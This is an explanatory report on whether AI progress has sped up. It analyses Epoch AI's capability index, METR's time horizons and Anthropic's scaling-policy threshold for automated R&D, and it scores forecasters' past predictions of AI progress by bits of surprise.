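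More frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, so the researchers prepared the data in four ways, one of which filled in the days between record-setting models with a straight line. Their main conclusions held in all four. They also removed observations, one at a time or in short blocks, to see whether a different curve would fit best.

The two separate lines predicted best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, so Epoch AI concluded that reasoning models brought a jump and a steeper slope. On any one measure, though, some of the smoothly steepening curves predicted nearly as well. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did so on a particular date. This matters for forecasting because progress continues at the new rate after a single break but keeps accelerating on a hyperbola.

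The two-line model also relied partly on hindsight. By April 2026, researchers knew that reasoning models had been important, and they split the data accordingly. A forecaster in early 2024 would not have known to make that split.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. One explanation Epoch AI offers involves reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Companies have used it heavily for coding with tools and many attempts, but haven't focused on conditions as restrictive as WeirdML's. The benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real break. The result is therefore weak evidence against acceleration in general, though it shows that the speedup on the other three measures may not carry over to every kind of task.

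### Why Epoch AI's slopes differ

Epoch AI has published two other analyses of the ECI, and their numbers don't match.

| | Earlier analysis | Later analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Models included | December 2021 to December 2025 | 2023 to September 2026 |
| What the researchers fitted | Two lines that must meet | Two separate lines |
| Slope before | 8.3 points a year | 6 points a year |
| Slope after | 15.5 points a year | 14 points a year |
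| When the change came | April 8, 2024 | September 2024, with the first reasoning models |

In its earlier analysis, Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend and kept the one with the smallest errors. The slope after it was 1.85 times the slope before. The bent line still scored better than a straight one after standard penalties for its extra complexity, with odds of about 6 to 1 under the stricter penalty. But the fit used only 17 record-setting models. In 2,000 random resamples of the data, the bent line beat the straight one 80 to 90% of the time, depending on the penalty. The 90% range for the speedup was 1.3 to 3.1 times.

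The slopes before the break differ mainly because the two analyses start at different dates. The earlier analysis includes models from 2021 and 2022, so it captures the steep climb to GPT-4. The later analysis by Epoch AI starts with GPT-4 and the flat year that followed.

The first reasoning models came out on September 12, 2024, five months after the supposed break in April, and the 90% range for the break's date ends in August. Forcing the two lines to meet can explain the difference in dates. In the later analysis, the reasoning line starts at 137.3, while the other line is at about 132.6 on the same day. The steeper line, extended backward, crosses the flatter one in February 2024. Two connected lines can't represent a sudden jump, so fitting them puts the bend months too early. The April break and the September arrival of reasoning models are probably the same event.

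The jump was 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the earlier rate of 6 points a year. This is tiny by AI Impacts' standards. The lasting effect came from the steeper slope. Over the next year the reasoning line gained 14 points, where the old trend would have added 6.

The public data show no second break. The record-setting reasoning models follow a straight line from September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so by this measure AI has been on a new steady trend. Anyone can test the next record against the range Epoch AI published. A record set on December 3, 2026 would fit the existing line with any score from 165.2 to 175.0. That range covers about eight months of progress, so one model would rarely establish another break. Several records in a row above the line would be much stronger evidence.

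### METR's doubling times

METR's time horizon gives a longer record, from GPT-2 in 2019 onward. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported a doubling time of about seven months. The growth rate from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate for the whole period, so the paper treated the trend as steady, though it noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. With data to the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the horizon's growth rate had increased by 40% around October 2024. The paper came out only five months after that, when there were too few new models to show a change in slope. A steady result soon after a possible break is therefore weak evidence that no break occurred.

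In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks, removed some flawed ones, and doubled the number that take people eight hours or more. It then calculated the doubling times on both the old and new sets.

| Models counted from | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row doesn't change because METR kept the old results for the earliest models, and the long baseline outweighs the revisions. In the other rows, the new tasks cut the doubling time by about a fifth, though the models were mostly the same. On the revised tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, so the line between them became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are better but probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

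In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This looks like further acceleration compared with the January figure of 131 days, but like a slowdown compared with 89 days. METR's 95% range for the 131-day figure is 107 to 161 days, which includes 110, so the doubling times alone give no good evidence of another break during 2026. The contrast with the original trend is much clearer, since the range for the period from 2019 is 162 to 223 days.

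The horizons themselves also moved well ahead of that original trend. In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and by November 2026 the best public models reached about 27 hours. Those five doublings took about 20 months, instead of the 35 they would have taken at the old rate. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, but the 27-hour figure would have to be more than four times too high for progress to have matched the original trend.

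Errors of this size occur when a benchmark nears saturation. If a model completes nearly every task, the few it fails determine where its curve crosses 50%. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR could place only between 5 and 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, or more than two years of progress at the original rate. An apparent acceleration that relies on one such model could be a statistical accident. Adding long tasks helps, but timing people on them is expensive. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January set and had estimated the rest.

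### Work that the curves leave out

Most of these measures cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Companies can also use automatic checks to train models by reinforcement learning, so the easiest skills to measure are often the easiest to improve. METR's November update included some work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results cover only one point in time, and nobody has a comparable series going back to 2023, so they can't show whether progress on judgment has sped up.

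Data from real work suggest that the level of a capability can be lower than on a benchmark, whether or not its growth rate also differs. Naam uses OpenAI's internal figures to argue that the length of task that agents complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The level is certainly lower than on METR's benchmark. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded 46% of the time on research tasks of two to four hours, which puts their 50% horizon below four hours, not near 27.

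The growth rate is harder to dismiss. For tasks of four to eight hours, the agents' success rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. In both months, doubling task length lowered success by 10 or 11 percentage points. Over the seven months, success on tasks of either length rose by 22 or 23 points, enough to offset about two doublings of task length. That is one doubling every three and a half months, which is close to METR's rate. This is a crude calculation from two dates at one company, and growth could be slower at 80% reliability, as Naam argues. But these figures suggest that a benchmark can greatly overstate what agents do in practice and still get their rate of improvement about right.

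Public data also leave out models that companies have not released. If the gap between a company's best model and its best product widens, public scores will understate its progress, as Zvi argues they did at Anthropic in 2026. Adding unreleased models to the chart can overstate progress instead, because an internal model is dated from when the company first tests it, perhaps months before customers could use it. If only the newest models are dated this way, the trend line will steepen where the dating method changes, even if progress did not speed up. Dating every model the same way avoids this error.

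### A change in kind or a change in budget

*How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years* suggests that the more interesting question is whether the recent acceleration is "a change in kind or a change in budget", and that benchmark curves can't settle it. Spending ten times as much on an old method may bend the curve in the same way as discovering a better one.

The objection is right about charts that plot the best score against the date, because they don't show how much computing each score took. A better test compares models on equal budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave older and newer models the same limits on how much text they could process during a task. Newer models scored higher at the largest budget and often began to succeed at smaller budgets than older models did. Bigger budgets during use therefore can't explain all of the improvement, although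 newer models may have cost more to train.

For training, researchers can hold performance fixed and measure how much computing power is needed to reach it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the amount needed for a given level of language performance halved every 8.4 months from 2012 to 2023, which is equivalent to having 2.7 times as much computing power each year. The computing power actually used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year over the past decade, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). Better methods and more computing power therefore both contributed heavily, with computing power contributing somewhat more on a logarithmic scale. *From AGI to ASI* also attributes most of the efficiency gains to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs, which looks more like Kuhn's normal science than a series of revolutions.

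But the two causes aren't fully separate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* describes one breakdown in which methods became 6,930 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Changes that depend on scale account for a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of only 2.6 that is independent of scale. Much of the benefit of the better methods therefore appeared only because companies were also training much larger models.

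Whether a trend has broken can depend on whether the measure accounts for computing power. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at choosing machine learning experiments. One of its measures is how much computing power the experts would need to match a model's final result. To match o1's, they needed only 7% of what the model had used. The trend in this measure has a break. Another measure, based only on the quality of the final result, has doubled about every 14.6 months with no statistically significant break. Chance alone would produce an apparent break as large as the one in the quality data about 12% of the time, and researchers usually want less than 5%, so the data neither establish a break in quality nor rule one out.

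The 2024 break in the ECI probably had both causes. Epoch AI points out that within a few months, companies began training models to reason step by step, did much more reinforcement learning, and let models use more computing power for each answer. Step-by-step reasoning is a new method, while the other two changes also required larger budgets.

Someone who only wants to know whether progress has sped up doesn't need to separate these causes, but they affect how long the faster rate can last. Notes in Epoch AI's data estimate that reinforcement learning took about 10% as much computing power as the initial training for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4, three months later, implied about 100%. Raising that figure from 10% to 100% less than doubles the total computing power, but another tenfold increase would make the total more than five times as large.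 If this shift produced much of the acceleration, progress could slow again unless computing budgets grow faster or researchers find another method that improves as quickly.

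## A threshold set in advance and tested at one company

Epoch AI and METR found the 2024 acceleration by looking back at existing data. Anthropic had written down in advance how much AI progress would have to speed up for it to call the change a "dramatic acceleration". In 2026, METR went into Anthropic and measured how much the company's progress had sped up.

### Two years of progress in one

The definition is part of Anthropic's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, which the company first published in September 2023. Version 3.4, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8 and gives two ways to cross the threshold for automated research. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress could accelerate dramatically for reasons that probably involve automating AI research.

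For an acceleration to count as dramatic, Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". The new rate has to be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D" (research and development).

It must also be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automated research or engineering, rather than to extra staff, computing power or general productivity. AI doesn't have to be the only cause, and Anthropic doesn't have to prove that it is the main one. And the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

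Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of gains into one, and those gains multiply. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power triples and methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to double the rate, because progress also depends on computing power.

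The baseline used to be the average growth rate from early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) compared that rate with a year's growth in the "effective training compute" of the world's most capable model, a measure that combines computing power with gains in efficiency. Version 3.0, from February 2026, kept those years. Readers pointed out that its wording could refer either to capabilities or to researchers' productivity, so Anthropic clarified it in version 3.1 on April 2.

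By version 3.4, the baseline no longer used fixed years. It now uses the fastest sustained period of progress, which is harder to beat than an average. But someone has to decide when AI's contributions to research became significant, and that decision determines which years count.

### Eight points in two months

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Mythos Preview. The company tracks its models with AECI, its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two connected lines to the scores and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

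Mythos scored about 161, roughly 8 points above Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out two months earlier. At the earlier rate of 15.7 points a year, that gain would have taken about six months. The size of the acceleration depended heavily on where Anthropic put the bend in its fitted lines. With the bend at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times, which is short of a doubling. With the bend at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.28 times, which is far more than a doubling and equivalent to more than eight months of earlier progress in two months.

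Claude Opus 4.7 came out soon afterward and was only 1 point above the old line, while Mythos was 5.8 points above it. That line rose 13.6 points a year, so Mythos was about five months ahead of trend, but one model can't show that the slope has changed.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd offered four explanations for Mythos. They lead to different expectations about later models.

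| Explanation | Todd's reasoning | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Chance or catching up | Mythos is one data point, and Anthropic had lagged on Epoch AI's index | Later models return to the old trend |
| An unusually large training run | Mythos costs about five times as much to use, so it may be about five times as large | Progress slows once spending can't keep growing as fast |
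| General skill at long tasks | A model that can plan and correct errors over weeks may also manage months | Scores keep accelerating, mainly on long tasks |
| AI speeding up research | Anthropic's staff reported large gains in productivity | Progress stays faster without faster growth in computing power |

Todd considered the most plausible explanations to be chance, catching up and a large training run. A reader of the post objected to the idea of general skill at long tasks, arguing that a junior developer who can finish a several-week task still can't lead a several-year project.

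Todd rejected the research explanation because the estimated speedup was too small. Anthropic's researchers said Mythos made them about four times as productive, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, estimated about 1.6 times. Todd estimated that a 1.6-fold gain would make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic estimated that even a fourfold gain would less than double the pace of progress.

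Todd then named five indicators to watch over the next three months:

- whether Mythos reached the 80% time horizon of about six hours that its AECI score implied
- whether the next one or two big models were also above trend on the ECI
- whether Anthropic's revenue stayed on its faster trend or slowed to OpenAI's
- whether better estimates appeared of how much AI helps researchers
- whether the price of computing power kept rising.

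Publishing such a list in advance makes it harder to explain away the results. The public index gave a fairly clear answer, because Claude Fable 5 was still on Epoch AI's existing trend line in June. But most of the indicators could show only whether the acceleration was real. Determining whether AI had caused it required better evidence from inside the company.

### Just under two

Anthropic had already published some evidence of this kind, from a staff survey. In May 2026 METR reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

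The amount of code staff write is less subjective, but also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. According to The Decoder, Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR calculated that an eightfold increase in code of the same quality would still imply that researchers' output had more than doubled. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions, and researchers' output can double without doubling the pace of AI progress.

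In August Anthropic published another risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes its public statement that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version that METR read, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

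METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". No measure of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

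The disagreement exposes a gap in the definition, which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling but has no rule for an estimate that falls just short and has a wide margin of error. If the threshold is meant as an early warning, it would arguably apply once a doubling became plausible, whereas confirming a doubling would need an estimate clearly above two.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

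METR's staff worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and headcount, records of code and internal surveys. According to passages Zvi quoted, their full report was about 100 pages long.

They published a shorter version on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Their main measurement was the growth of Anthropic's AECI scores, which had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The company had therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate.

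Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of these models, whose training ended between July and October.

METR also made a judgment based on evidence beyond AECI. Most of the staff on the project thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. The team disagreed, and much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

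Of Todd's explanations, chance is now less likely, because the rise no longer depends on Mythos alone. METR was also confident that the speedup did not come from faster growth in training compute, although Anthropic was still adding computing power. Mythos may have been an unusually large training run, but that can't explain the speedup over the whole year.

The possibility that Anthropic was just catching up with other companies is harder to rule out. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. We would expect this drop if Anthropic had started behind and closed the gap. But METR had unreleased models only from Anthropic, so the combined data may understate recent progress elsewhere. Different ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

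METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, mostly to models that assist human researchers. It thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025.

METR said the overall estimate could be too high because AECI consists mainly of tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's earlier growth had been unusually slow. It said the estimate could also be too low because some growth rates had risen again recently, and because AECI had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

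### What the public cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. This included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress and the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. METR could say that its conclusions depended on this material but couldn't publish it.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

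The public version therefore gives better evidence for the size of the acceleration than for its cause. METR's independence helps, since it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they give it access to their models. But outsiders still cannot reproduce the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

The staff surveys don't fill this gap. In informal Slack polls, employees using Anthropic's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

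People can even be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the summary of a 2025 METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. The programmers believed afterward that AI had cut their time by 20%, but they had actually taken 19% longer with it. The trial shows how inaccurate programmers' own estimates can be, though it can't show that AI slows them today, because the tools have improved enormously since then.

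The survey question can also be interpreted in more than one way. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a strict interpretation of the earlier fourfold figure, in which Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up to have every technical employee work four hours for every hour that passed. Someone could also report a fourfold gain just because they finish a few coding tasks in a quarter of the time.

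### Crossed or not

Ajeya Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Earlier that week, Anthropic had written in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

The condition about the cause is easier to satisfy. If AI produced 80% of the extra speed, AI alone raised the rate from 1 to about 1.7. The policy doesn't require AI to produce the whole doubling, so 1.7 is enough for a "substantial" contribution. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident about this. If Anthropic expects the rate to rise from 1.9 to 2 or more, the word "expect" supports Cotra's reading.

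Cotra also worked out how much AI would have to help researchers to double the overall rate. Suppose better methods contribute a share $s$ of normal progress on a logarithmic scale, and computing power contributes the rest at an unchanged pace. Better methods must then arrive $k$ times as fast, where

$$s\,k + (1-s) = 2, \qquad k = 1 + \frac{1}{s}$$

$k$ is 3 if methods contribute half of progress and 2.5 if they contribute two-thirds. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speedup.

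Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumed that labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, so research output grows with the square root of labor. Under that assumption, researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast. New ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up, which raises the figure to perhaps 10.

That is close to the 12 that employees reported, but both numbers are very uncertain, so the match is weak evidence. The formula is more useful for showing that a large productivity gain can have a modest effect. If methods contribute half of progress, making researchers four times as fast makes overall progress only 1.5 times as fast.

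The main objection to Cotra's conclusion is that the baseline should include other companies' models, since the policy refers to progress in AI as a whole and the 2025 version named the world's most capable model. With those models included, METR's estimate is 1.4, well short of a doubling. Even the estimate based on Anthropic's own models falls from 1.9 to about 1.5 if the company's growth before October 2025 was 20% below a fair baseline.

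On Epoch AI's public index, the choice of years can completely change the verdict. Record scores have risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The table compares that rate with three possible baselines, using the slopes from Epoch AI's two analyses.

| Baseline | Earlier rate, points a year | Speedup | Two years of progress in one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to September 2024 | 6 | 2.3 times | Yes |
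| December 2021 to April 2024 | 8.3 | 1.7 times | No |
| September 2024 to October 2025 | 14 | 1.0 times | No |

Under the policy's rule about the fastest sustained rate, the last row would apply if AI contributed little to research before October 2025, and a doubling would then require 28 points a year. If AI's contribution was already significant in late 2024, the rule would exclude those fast years and the threshold would be much lower.

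Anthropic's models were therefore close to a doubling by October 2026, and may have passed it. The evidence for a doubling across the whole industry is much weaker. McCandlish said on November 5 that Anthropic would publish its analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands relative to the policy. To settle whether its models have passed a doubling, the company would have to specify which models and years form the baseline and how it treats an estimate whose margin of error includes a factor of two.

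### A limit based on predicting text

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of threshold. AI companies would agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, and each company would demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing a limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

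A language model reads text in small pieces and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, its perplexity over $N$ pieces is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. Lower perplexity is better, and calculating it doesn't require a panel of experts or a set of tasks.

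A perplexity limit would apply to the level of a capability, while Anthropic's threshold applies to how fast the capability improves. Companies could therefore check a limit without agreeing on a baseline period or on what caused the progress. They would still have to agree on which text to use for the measurement, because some text is much easier to predict.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing the company's perplexity figures and offering to collaborate. Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its predictions of text. This is a serious problem for detecting acceleration, because companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning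 around the time of the 2024 break and perplexity could have missed much of that change.

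## Comparing progress with what forecasters expected

Perplexity scores a language model by the probabilities it gave to the text that came next. Almost the same calculation can score people who forecast AI progress. If someone recorded a probability $p$ for the outcome that later occurred, the surprise in bits is

$$S = -\log_2 p$$

An outcome the forecaster thought 50% likely carries 1 bit of surprise, the same as the result of a fair coin toss. An outcome thought 25% likely carries 2 bits, 5% about 4.3, and 1% about 6.6. Each additional bit means the forecaster thought the outcome half as likely.

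To run the test, an analyst collects forecasts recorded in advance, each with a probability and a clear rule for deciding what happened. The analyst then checks the outcomes and adds up the bits. A prediction that "AI will soon transform science" can't be included because it has neither a probability nor a rule.

The collection must also include the breakthroughs that never came. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to each of 20 breakthroughs, and one happens. That one brings 4.3 bits and the 19 failures bring 0.07 bits each, for a total of 5.7. This is exactly what the forecaster should have expected. If $p$ is the true chance of an event, the average surprise is

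$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 0.29 bits for a 5% event and 5.7 for 20 of them. A news story about the one breakthrough would describe a 1-in-20 shock, although the forecasts were as good as they could be. If 4 of the 20 had happened, the total would have been 18.5 bits, more than three times the expected amount, and the forecaster would have had good reason to think again.

The number of bits doesn't show the direction of the error, so the analyst has to note separately whether progress was faster or slower than expected.

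### The record up to 2025

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for several AI benchmarks. The best model then scored 6.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but a Google model reached 50.3%, roughly what they had expected for 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. However, models' resistance to deliberately misleading images improved more slowly than predicted.

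A larger test began in 2022, when 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were superforecasters, who had excellent records of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities each group had assigned to four AI outcomes. QuALITY is a reading comprehension benchmark, and the last row is about a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students.

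| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% (3.4 bits) | 21.4% (2.2 bits) |
| MMLU score | 7.2% (3.8 bits) | 25% (2.0 bits) |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% (2.3 bits) | 43.5% (1.2 bits) |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | 2.3% (5.4 bits) | 8.6% (3.5 bits) |

The superforecasters' surprises add up to about 15 bits, and the experts' to about 9. All four outcomes depended on language models getting better, so a forecaster who misjudged that improvement would have missed all four. The total is therefore closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. Fifteen bits would mean a coincidence of about 1 in 32,000 only if the outcomes were independent.

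The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected machines to remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. General caution about new technology is therefore unlikely to be the only reason they underestimated AI.

Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 have been settled. On those, individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better, but it didn't clearly beat the trend algorithm. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) had raised this possibility, noting that crude extrapolation beat experts at predicting politics and that long-run progress in many technologies is surprisingly regular. An analyst should therefore score a mechanical extrapolation alongside the human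 forecasts. If a result surprised people but matched the extrapolation, the error was probably in their expectations.

Surveys of AI researchers are larger but harder to score. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them in October 2023, and the expected time until human-level AI was one to five decades shorter than in a nearly identical survey 14 months earlier. The answers also depended heavily on wording. Researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about automating every occupation, which is nearly the same event, they gave a date 69 years later, 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with selection bias and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen.

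### A fast year that some people expected

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI progress in 2025. The 421 people who answered were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | Starting value | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
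|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

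These forecasters were very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. They underestimated scores on Cybench by 20 points and OSWorld by nearly 13, and overestimated SWE-bench by 7. They were much further off on revenue, partly because AI Digest had given them an outdated starting figure. Even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, the two- to threefold growth many people expected would have given at most $19.2 billion.

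The forecasters also gave probabilities for whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The total surprise was 3.1 bits, only slightly more than the average of 2.8 bits given by the formula.

Other forecasters found the same progress astonishing. In August 2025, Benjamin Todd joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group that answers regular surveys for the Forecasting Research Institute. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) recalls forecasting a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. AI Digest's readers made their forecast about eight months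 before Todd, with less information, but they expected the faster pace to continue.

Todd gives two reasons for having been too cautious. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous few months would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. These mistakes could explain why the forecasts were too low even if AI progress didn't accelerate again after they were made.

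### Mathematics problems that came decades early

AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 is the best case for the surprise test, because many people had recorded forecasts about it. The problem is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In 2023, AI researchers thought AI's solution of such a problem was 27 years away, in 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. Todd reports that a survey of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024, less than two years before the solution, gave a median of about 2054, slightly later than the 2023 estimate.

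Converting a median date into bits of surprise requires an assumption about how the chance of a solution changes over time. If the chance was the same every year and the total reached 50% after 30 years, the probability of a solution by September 2026 would have been about 4%, which corresponds to 4.7 bits of surprise. Researchers who expected the yearly chance to rise would have given a lower probability, so their surprise would be greater.

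In August and September 2025, the 277 members of the expert panel estimated the probability that AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports medians of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A solution in 2026 therefore carried at least 3.3 bits of surprise. Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027, which corresponds to 3.8 bits.

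The experts' reasons are more useful than the medians. Those who gave high probabilities often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that a solution was perhaps a year to 18 months away. Those who gave low probabilities pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of anyone solving another by the end of 2027 was about 9%, almost the same as the median forecast for AI. Many also thought such problems needed deep new concepts that language models couldn't supply. Some experts noted that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, and thought this made the early dates nearly impossible. That reason has nothing to do with AI's ability, so the surprise about what AI could do may be smaller than 3.3 bits for some of them.

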